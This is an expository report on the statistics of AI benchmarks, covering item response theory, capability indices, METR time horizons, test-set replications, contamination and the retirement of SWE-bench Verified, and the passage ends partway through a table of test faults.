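Few published benchmarks follow all of these steps. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. GPT-4o mini, a language model, narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then kept 445. In a check on 50 articles, GPT-4o mini had wrongly excluded one of the nine that should have been kept.

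| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon they measured | 78.2% |
| Had a contested definition, among those that gave one | 47.8% |
| Offered evidence of validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with other benchmarks for similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers often disagreed about how to classify an article. Two of them separately coded a random sample of 46 articles and agreed on 68.1% of answers on average, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.524. They agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether an article defined its phenomenon. For a yes-or-no question, that is a chance-corrected agreement of 2 × 0.537 − 1, or about 0.07, which is barely better than chance. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.32 on whether the definition was contested and 0.31 on whether there was evidence of validity.

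The figure of 78.2% is therefore much less precise than it looks. The share of contested definitions is uncertain for another reason. The appendix counts 225 contested and 203 widely agreed definitions, which would make the share about 53%, so "roughly half" is a fair summary. The standard for evidence of validity was also generous, since an author's suggestion that a design better captured users' intentions could count.

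The review's checklist is more useful than its percentages. It asks designers to define the phenomenon, measure only that, sample representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Error analysis is a valuable addition to the steps above because it can reveal that a test measures the wrong thing. For instance, if most of the chatbot's mistaken refusals involved one word, the test might be measuring a reaction to that word. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, but they ask designers to publish the completed checklist and explain what they skipped.

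The keyword search missed benchmarks that go by other names. The abstract of *XSTest* calls it a "test suite" and never uses the word "benchmark", so the search would have missed it. The review also left out tests that companies released without peer review, work in specialist journals, and benchmarks that need audio or video. It stopped at 2024, before most current tests of AI agents appeared.

### Practice since 2024

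Expectations for benchmark design have risen. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track "Evaluations and Datasets" and asked authors to explain which claims a dataset supports, under what assumptions and with what limits. In its guidelines, it also tells reviewers to assess how rigorously a benchmark's designers chose its tasks and items. Some designers have also adopted Bean and colleagues' recommendations. *CRAwLeR* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for finding relevant legal texts, uses them to criticise how earlier benchmarks in its field sampled items and defined their scope.

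There is much less evidence that the benchmarks themselves have improved. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 on evaluating AI agents reported no chance-corrected agreement, though Caban selected the papers to illustrate particular problems. In Yu and colleagues' review, 38% of safety benchmarks based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard, and 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. That review mixes older and newer benchmarks, so it cannot show a trend.

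Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, whose draft was open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. To find out whether practice has improved, researchers would need to apply the same questions to benchmarks from before and after 2024, with at least two people coding each paper.

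## The view that test items need calibration on a common scale

Even on a carefully built test, the percentage score depends on which items the designers chose. The designers of the refusal test could raise the chatbot's error rate by writing trickier requests. This dependence also makes published benchmarks hard to compare. Leading models have come close to the maximum on MMLU, while Google's Gemini 3.1 scored only 44.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions, which was then the top score. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that the newer test is clearly harder, but that it is difficult to say by how much.

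Supporters of calibration want to separate a model's ability from the difficulty of the items, since a percentage score combines the two. Exam boards do this so that candidates who sit a hard version of a test are not at a disadvantage. Once evaluators know how hard each item is, they can compare models that answered different items. They can also replace a test that is no longer useful and still compare new results with old ones.

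### From one parameter to four

The simplest model in item response theory is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It gives the chance of a correct answer as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test taker's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if the model is one unit above the item, 88% at two units and 95% at three.

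In the Rasch model, every item separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Real items differ in this, and a four-option question also gives even the weakest model something to gain by guessing. The fullest common version adds three parameters to cover these cases:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

| Parameter | What it describes | Value in the Rasch model |
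|---|---|---|
| *θ*, ability | The model's position on the scale | Estimated |
| *b*, difficulty | The item's position on the scale | Estimated |
| *a*, discrimination | How steeply the chance of success rises with ability | 1 |
| *c*, lower asymptote | The chance that a very weak model gets the item right | 0 |
| *d*, upper asymptote | The chance that a very strong model gets the item right | 1 |

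The two-parameter model estimates *a* and *b* for each item, the three-parameter model adds *c*, and the four-parameter model adds *d*. Suppose a tested model's ability rises from one unit below an item's difficulty to one unit above it. If *a* is 2, its chance of success rises from 12% to 88%. If *a* is 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%, so a right answer on that item is much weaker evidence of ability.

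Psychologists introduced *d* to allow for careless slips by able people. In machine learning it can also reveal a wrong answer key, since strong models will rarely give the answer it marks as correct. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted each item with *d* fixed at 1 and again with *d* fixed at 0, and flagged items that the second curve fitted better. Of the 200 items they ranked as most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels according to a panel of strong models.

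### Estimating the parameters from a table of answers

The raw data are a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. Evaluators know neither the abilities nor the difficulties at the start, so they have to estimate both from the same table. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe a standard way of doing this:

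1. Make rough guesses, for example by treating an item as hard if most models miss it.
2. Hold the item parameters fixed, and find the ability that makes each model's answers most probable.
3. Hold the abilities fixed, and find the parameters that make the answers to each item most probable.
4. Reset the scale to its agreed origin and unit, and repeat from step 2 until the estimates stop changing.

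In the Rasch model, step 2 finds the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. Suppose a model answers two of three items correctly, and the items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. Its estimated ability is about 0.8, because the expected number of right answers at that ability is two. If another model also answers two of three correctly, but its items have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2, its estimated ability is about 1.8, one unit higher, even though both models scored 67%.

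A model that gets every item right could have any ability above some level, so evaluators usually add a mild assumption about how abilities are distributed, which keeps the estimate finite. Similarly, if every model gets an item right, or every model gets it wrong, the answers set only an upper or lower limit on its difficulty. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, about 8% of their data, because all the generative models had given the same answer.

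The step back to an agreed scale is necessary because the answers determine only the relative positions of models and items. For example, a model of ability 1 has a 62% predicted chance of success on an item with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 1. If we multiply the ability and difficulty by 10, add 130 to each, and divide the discrimination by 10, the ability becomes 140, the difficulty 135 and the discrimination 0.1, but the predicted chance is still 62%. Both sets of numbers fit any data equally well, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit, as Anders Celsius did for temperature. Land and Bikel set the average ability of their models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Others give a familiar benchmark or model a fixed value.

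The precision of item estimates depends on the number and abilities of the models tested. When all the models have abilities close to an item's difficulty, the standard error of that difficulty is about 0.2 with 100 models and 0.4 with 25. School tests often have thousands of candidates, while Takayama and Shimizu note that AI evaluators may have only tens or hundreds of distinct models. Querying one model repeatedly reduces noise in its answers but does not increase the number of models. Land and Bikel had 114 models and 20,986 items, so fitting a full four-parameter model would have meant estimating about 80,000 parameters. They instead estimated the abilities first, using a simpler statistical model and 16,300 well-behaved items, and then fitted each item separately with the abilities held fixed.

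### Why a nearly solved benchmark measures strong models poorly

An item provides the most information about a model when its answer is hardest to predict. If a model has a 95% chance of success, a right answer hardly changes anyone's estimate of its ability. For the two-parameter model, the information from a test and the standard error of the estimated ability are

$$I(\theta) = \sum_j a_j^2 P_j(\theta)\,[1 - P_j(\theta)] \qquad SE(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{I(\theta)}}$$

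where $P_j(\theta)$ is the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ gets item *j* right. With 100 Rasch items whose difficulty exactly matches the model's ability, each item contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total is 25, and the standard error is 1/√25 = 0.2. If the items are three units too easy, each contributes only about 0.045, and the standard error is about 0.47.

| Model's ability minus item difficulty | Expected score | Standard error with 100 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
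|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.47 | 553 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.75 | 1,415 |

A benchmark separates models less well as scores approach 100%, even though the usual error bars get smaller. On 100 items, the standard error of the score falls from 5 percentage points at 50% to about 2 at 95%. But an extra half unit of ability adds 12 points to a score of 50% and less than 2 points to a score of 95%, so the differences between models shrink faster than the standard error.

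A test that is far too hard has the same weakness. Adding items helps in either case, but choosing better ones usually helps more. An item with a discrimination of 2 provides four times as much information at its own difficulty as a Rasch item does, so 25 such items can provide as much as 100 Rasch items. Guessing on a four-option question removes 40% of the information when ability equals difficulty.

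### Linking two tests

Suppose a model of ability 1 takes a test on which every item has a difficulty of 0, and scores 73%. The organiser then writes a replacement, and the new items turn out to have a difficulty of 0.5. The model's expected score on them is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1 - 0.5)}} \approx 62\%$$

The model's accuracy has fallen by 11 points, although no items leaked and nobody tuned it to the old test. The same two scores could also come from a model whose true ability is 0.5, if leaked items had raised its old score from 62% to 73% and the new items were no harder. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell which case is true.

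Shared items can. If the organiser kept some of the old items private, they can go into the new test alongside the new items.

| Explanation | Old public items | Old private items | New items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new items are harder | 73% | 73% | 62% |
| Leakage or overfitting raised the old score | 73% | 62% | 62% |

The organiser needs enough private items to detect the difference. For a score of 73%, the margin of error is about 9 points with 100 items and about 4 with 400. The items must also have stayed private. If the model had seen them too, it would score higher on them than on the new items, as it would if the new items were harder.

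Where no private items exist, models that took both tests can link them. Models trained before the old test was published cannot have adapted to it. If their results on the two tests imply that the new items are half a unit harder, a newer model that scored 73% on the old test should score about 62% on the new one. If it scores 50% instead, its ability on the new test is only 0.5, half a unit lower than on the old test, which suggests that its old score was inflated. But this works only if the older models' scores on the old test are not inflated. If they all were, the inflation would look exactly like extra difficulty in the new items.

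The same increase in difficulty lowers different models' scores by different amounts. If the items become half a unit harder, a model of ability 0 loses about 12 points, while a model of ability 3 loses only about 3. Harder items alone could therefore explain why the better models lost less accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

Shared items can also link two scales with different zero points. Suppose two groups of models take different tests that have twenty items in common, and each calibration sets its group's average ability to zero. The shared items have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the first scale and −0.3 on the second. Adding 0.5 to every ability and difficulty on the second scale makes the two scales comparable.

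### Shorter tests and adaptive tests

Once evaluators have calibrated the items, they can leave out the uninformative ones. tinyBenchmarks keeps 100 items per benchmark, and metabench keeps an average of 143. But a fixed short test gives weak and strong models the same questions, and no single set can suit both.

An adaptive test chooses questions for each test taker. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this method to models in training, when developers test the same model again and again as it improves. They first used the results of 102 other models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the items in six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, then works as follows:

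1. Give the model a first item, which is the same for everyone.
2. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
3. Choose the unused item with the most information at that ability. After a right answer this is usually a harder item, and after a wrong one an easier item.
4. Repeat until the budget of items runs out or the standard error is small enough.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 61 to 94 saved versions of each of six models. They measured the error in predicting a model's rank on one benchmark from its result on another benchmark of the same ability, and how much its score varied from one saved version to the next. Lower numbers are better for both.

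| Items per benchmark | Method | Average error in predicted rank | Jumpiness of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 29.0 |
| 10 | Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 18.2 |
| 10 | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| 500 | Random items, percentage correct | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| 500 | Random items, estimated ability | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| 500 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.3 | 4.9 |

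Replacing the percentage with an ability estimate accounts for more than half of the improvement in prediction with 10 items, and nearly all of it with 500. The steadier scores on larger tests come from choosing the items adaptively. This may explain why scores from tinyBenchmarks, which uses a fixed set, fluctuated more than scores from 100 random items (30.5 compared with 19.8).

Adaptive testing also avoided bad questions, because mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination. A random selection of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive selection. The number of items needed for a given precision rose from about 20 early in training to more than 80 midway, so any fixed-length test would have been too long at one stage or too short at another.

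The method depends on earlier models having solved at least some of the hard items. If no earlier model solved an item, its estimated difficulty is just "very high", and the calibration cannot rank such items by difficulty. A new model better than all the earlier ones will soon start solving these items, so Hofmann and colleagues recommend recalibrating regularly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

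The research group Epoch AI uses the same mathematics to combine whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treated each benchmark as if it were a single item and predicted a model's score on it as

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model *m*, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all the possible pairs. Shared models link the rest. If an early model took benchmarks A and B, and a later model took B and C, then B connects the two models and all three benchmarks. The researchers excluded models with three or fewer scores to make these connections stronger.

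Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led the index in October 2026 with 169 each. GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon had 166.

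These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in at least one published estimate. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. If the October scores are about as uncertain, three points are not enough to rank the top five models definitively. The scores also change over time. An earlier analysis, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, listed Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI refits the index whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if its own results have not.

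A single score suits models whose abilities rise together, an assumption that Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Lee reported separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The overall index would have misled someone choosing a model to write code.

People also use such scales to measure the speed of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR used Anthropic's own capability index to estimate a 1.9-fold acceleration at the company. Both findings assume that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. That assumption is much stronger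 than choosing a zero and a unit, because the spacing between scores comes from the assumed shape of the curves.

### METR's time horizon

A score of 169 means nothing to someone who does not know the index. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks that it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method as item response theory with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. METR's original version fits a curve for each model:

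$$\log\left(\frac{p(t)}{1 - p(t)}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t \qquad \text{50\% time horizon} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and $\beta$ is how quickly that chance falls each time the task length doubles. A model with a horizon of four hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6 would complete about 80% of 48-minute tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. A four-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can reliably complete four-hour tasks.

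METR also publishes 80% horizons, but these are not independent estimates. METR (2026) notes that because each curve has only two parameters, a model that improves on the longest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. A 99% horizon would be more useful to anyone who needs reliability, but METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

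Easy items became a problem for time horizon estimates in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributed this wide interval to a task set that the best models had nearly solved. The set had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses.

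METR also had a linking problem when it revised its tasks in January 2026. Its time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, though the models had not changed (METR, 2026). METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days.

In November 2026 METR published a new version with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

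The time humans take to complete a task is a good scale only if it tracks how hard the task is for models. It generally does, although Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for models. A rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The time horizon also agrees fairly well with Epoch's index. Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of a model's horizon from its estimated capability with an R² of 0.85.

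### Setting a pass mark or a human baseline

Calibration ranks models and measures the distances between them, but people still have to decide what level is good enough. Licensing exams often use the Angoff method for this. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates that person's chance of answering each item correctly. The average of these estimates becomes the pass mark.

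If all the items have a difficulty of 0 and the panel sets the pass mark at 73%, that mark corresponds to an ability of 1. On a later version with items of difficulty 0.5, the equivalent mark is 62%. An organiser who kept the mark at 73% would unintentionally raise the required ability to 1.5. Most of the items should have difficulties near the pass mark, where errors matter. With a standard error of 0.2, evaluators cannot confidently pass or fail a model within about 0.4 of the pass mark.

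A human baseline replaces the imagined candidate with real people. Evaluators have to choose whom to test, how long to give them and how to treat failed attempts, and each choice affects the baseline. METR typically had about four software engineers attempt each task and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid successes, METR used an expert's estimate instead.

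Leaving out failed attempts makes the tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the engineers METR recruited were systematically faster or slower than typical ones by about as much as individual engineers differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the tasks equally does not alter the trend. The horizon is therefore more reliable as a measure of progress than as a measure of how long a task a model can complete.

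Epoch AI set a different kind of standard by grading models as it would grade its own staff. It gave six models 11 tasks from its regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research, along with about as much context as a new employee would get. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. This standard is easy to understand, but it is specific to one employer, and an average over 11 tasks is not very precise.

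### A good scale for the wrong construct

Item response theory measures whatever makes some models succeed where others fail, without checking what that is. Among the law questions whose right answer tends to be the longest option, an item will seem easier if its right answer stands out more by length, and models that favour long options will get high ability estimates. The curves might fit well, with small standard errors and well-linked editions, even though the scale measures a tendency to choose long answers. A scale can also mix several abilities. For example, Ai2's *BenchMIRT* found that results on some safety benchmarks partly reflect general reasoning.

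Takayama and Shimizu define ability as performance within one benchmark's domain and one way of running the test, and they warn against reading it as general intelligence or reasoning.

The most widely used scales also depend mainly on tasks that a computer can grade. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find any AI-designed evaluation useful. Epoch AI repeated its staff test with newer models the same month. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard for employees.

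## What a lower score on a new test set shows

Standard image classifiers that scored about 93% on CIFAR-10 scored about 85% on new test images that researchers collected for it in 2018. The models may have overfitted the original test images, in which case part of several years' reported progress was not real. Another possibility is that the new images were harder. The progress would then be real, but the
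original scores would hold only for images as easy as the original ones.

A fall like this has at least six possible causes, and each should leave its own pattern across many models of different ages.

| Cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting | Newer models fall more, because developers had longer to tune them on the old test. Gains on the old test shrink on the new one. |
| Contamination | Models trained before the old test was published do not fall. Later models fall by uneven amounts, depending on their training data. |
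| Distribution shift | Even models too old to have adapted can fall. Rankings may change if the new population suits some models better. |
| Harder items | All models fall by about the same distance on an ability scale. In percentage points, models near 50% fall most. |
| Changed scoring or setup | Scores on the old items also change when researchers rerun them in the new way. |
| Chance | Changes are small, and smaller still on larger tests. |

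Harder items are one kind of distribution shift, but they produce a more specific pattern. Chance is the easiest cause to rule out, because it rarely changes a score on 10,000 items by more than a percentage point.

### CIFAR-10 with new images

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) repeated the steps the benchmark's creators had followed to choose their images. Those images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under about 75,000 nouns. Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact duplicate in Tiny Images, so the researchers could look up which nouns the creators had used. The most common noun for the airplane class was "stealth bomber", so a new set full of passenger jets would have been a different test.

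The researchers collected new pictures for the 25 most common nouns in each class, in their original proportions. One researcher did the job of the student labellers and picked about 9,000 candidates, and another did the supervisor's job and removed unclear ones. They also removed near-duplicates of the old images, which left about 2,000 pictures. Nobody ran a classifier on the new set until it was finished.

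All 30 models scored lower on the new images. The best one fell from 97.1% to 93.0%, and weaker models generally fell further. The ranking hardly changed, and models that scored one point higher on the old test scored about 1.6 points higher on the new one. Adding Cutout, a training technique that hides part of each image, raised one network's old score by only 0.12 points but its new score by about 1.5. Retuning the models' training settings recovered only about 0.6 points of the fall.

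In percentage points, the newer models lost less accuracy than the older ones, which is the opposite of what overfitting should produce. But error rates roughly doubled for simpler networks such as VGG and ResNet, and tripled for some of the more accurate ones.

### ImageNet and the slope above 1

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues drew new photographs from Flickr, the original source, and limited them to uploads from a similar period. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select every image that contained a given object. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it, which roughly measures how clearly it shows the object. For the main new test set, they chose 10,000 images to match the selection frequencies of the old images.

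Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, but the ranking of the models again stayed almost the same. The slope of new accuracy against old accuracy was 1.11, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 1.19, so a model that scored ten points higher than another on the old test scored about eleven points higher on the new one, on average.

The drop in accuracy depended heavily on which images the researchers kept. When they kept the images with the highest selection frequencies, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test set. It was 3.2 points lower with a minimum frequency of 70%, and 11.8 points lower with matched frequencies. Overfitting to the old test set can't explain the differences among these three sets, because all of them were new.

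Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of how harder images could produce such regular results. Suppose that each model has a skill $s$ and that the difficulties of the images follow a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A model's accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a position on the standard normal curve into a proportion, so that 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every model should move down this curve by the same distance. The last column of the table applies the conversion to accuracies from the 2019 study.

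| Benchmark and model | Old score | New score | Fall in points | Fall on the normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, VGG | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 0.35 |
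| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |

On CIFAR-10, the drops in accuracy differ by a factor of four in percentage points, but the distances on the curve are nearly equal. On ImageNet, AlexNet lost more points than both the more accurate models and the less accurate Fisher-vector method, as expected for a model with accuracy near 50%. Harder images are therefore enough to explain the slope above 1, without assuming that newer networks are especially robust.

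A slope above 1 doesn't rule out a little overfitting, because harder items push the slope above 1 by themselves. The result also depends on the choice of curve. On the logistic curve that item response theory uses, the best CIFAR-10 network falls by 1.06 units and the random-features method by 0.78, which is consistent with modest overfitting by the newer model.

Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that years of reusing the test set could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount without changing the ranking or the slope. They think only a new test set drawn from exactly the same population could reveal this.

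### Noise in the matching of old and new images

The new ImageNet images were much harder than the old ones, even though they were chosen to match the old ones' selection frequencies. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the difference to the matching itself.

They explain the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins that landed heads all ten times, about one in a thousand. Their results match those of the rigged coins, but on the next ten flips they will average five heads.

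Many of the unfiltered Flickr photographs show the object poorly, and with only ten workers per image, some of these got a high selection frequency by luck. The old ImageNet photographs had already passed one round of selection, so a high selection frequency was more likely to reflect a clear image. Matching old and new images on measured selection frequency therefore paired clear old images with less clear new ones.

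Engstrom and colleagues give a simplified model in which the finished set is a blend of the intended images and unfiltered ones. With *n* workers per image, the intended share is

$$\frac{n}{n + \alpha + \beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how clarity varies in the unfiltered pool. If both are 2, ten workers give a set that is 71% as intended and 29% like the raw pool. Forty workers would raise the intended share to 91%, but no finite number would remove the bias entirely.

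To measure the real effect, the researchers showed each new image and each of a sample of the old ones to 40 workers. In the original study, the new images had seemed slightly clearer, with an average selection frequency of 73% compared with 71% for the old ones. With 40 workers per image, the new images were less clear, at 80.7% compared with 85.2%. The researchers also rebuilt the new test set from the original data using five workers per image instead of ten, and the fall in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as the coin argument implies.

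They then estimated how the models would have scored if the new images had been as clear as the old.

| Method | Remaining fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points (± 1.0) |
| Reweighting by the new readings | 5.7 points |
| Adding a standard correction for noise in those readings (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| Modelling the true selection frequencies directly | 3.6 points (± 1.5) |

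By the last estimate, the matching accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 70%. The other 3.6 could come from overfitting or from another difference between the images, and Engstrom and colleagues could not separate the two.

The correction should also bring the slope closer to 1. Under the normal-curve model, if harder images alone lowered accuracy by about 3.6 points, the slope would be roughly 1.05. Gains on the old test would still carry over in full, but the slope would give less support to the claim that newer models had an increased advantage on new images.

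### MNIST, Kaggle and SQuAD

MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 handwritten digits for testing but distributed only 10,000. In 2019 Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou reconstructed the creators' processing steps and recovered the other 50,000. Error rates on the recovered digits differed slightly from the published ones, but the classifiers' ranking stayed broadly the same. Because nobody had to imitate the original selection of images, this is better evidence than ImageNet that heavy reuse of the test set did little damage, although digits are an easy task.

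Roelofs and her colleagues found little serious overfitting in Kaggle competitions, which have nearly the same design because the public and hidden test portions usually come from one dataset. However, most of these competitions last only a few months, while researchers had worked on CIFAR-10 for almost a decade.

In 2020, John Miller and colleagues built four new test sets for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. Models kept their scores on the one that used new Wikipedia passages, and the researchers found no evidence of adaptive overfitting. The other three used different kinds of text, and the models' average scores fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. People answering the same questions lost little or nothing. In this case, distribution shift lowered scores much more than reuse of the original test set did.

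### Fresh problems for language models

None of these older models had seen their test questions on the web during training. To check whether language models had, the data company Scale AI commissioned GSM1k in 2024, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. The new problems were matched to the old ones on how often people solved them and how many steps the solutions took. Accuracy was up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Some model families, including Phi and Mistral, dropped systematically, while many leading models lost little. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to drop further. Contamination would produce this pattern, since harder problems would have lowered the scores of all models of similar ability.

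Later tests have used problems that did not exist when developers trained the models. MathArena, a project launched in 2025, runs models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems are released. MathArena reported strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 AIME, but the leading models also did well on new competitions, so memorization explained only part of their success.

Lower scores on new coding problems have been harder to interpret. When Scale AI introduced SWE-Bench Pro in 2025, GPT-5 solved about 23% of the problems from public code and 15% of those from companies' private code. Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% and 18%. Models cannot have read the private code on the web, which may explain the lower scores, but that code may also be harder or less conventional. With fewer than 300 private problems, Claude's three-point lead on them is well within the margin of error.

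A higher score on new items is no easier to interpret. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, mention a related benchmark on which a model did better on problems from after its training cutoff. They warn that these problems were few and may have been easier.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI coding agents in 2025. Its 500 problems come from 12 public Python projects. The agent receives a description of a bug and the code from before the bug was fixed, and writes a fix without seeing the tests. It succeeds if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the rest of the code still works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

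In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and many tests rejected correct code.

To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced hard-to-guess details of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced its description and the exact change to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original fix word for word. These examples prove that the models had been exposed to some of the problems, but they don't show how much this raised the models' scores.

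To audit the tests, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

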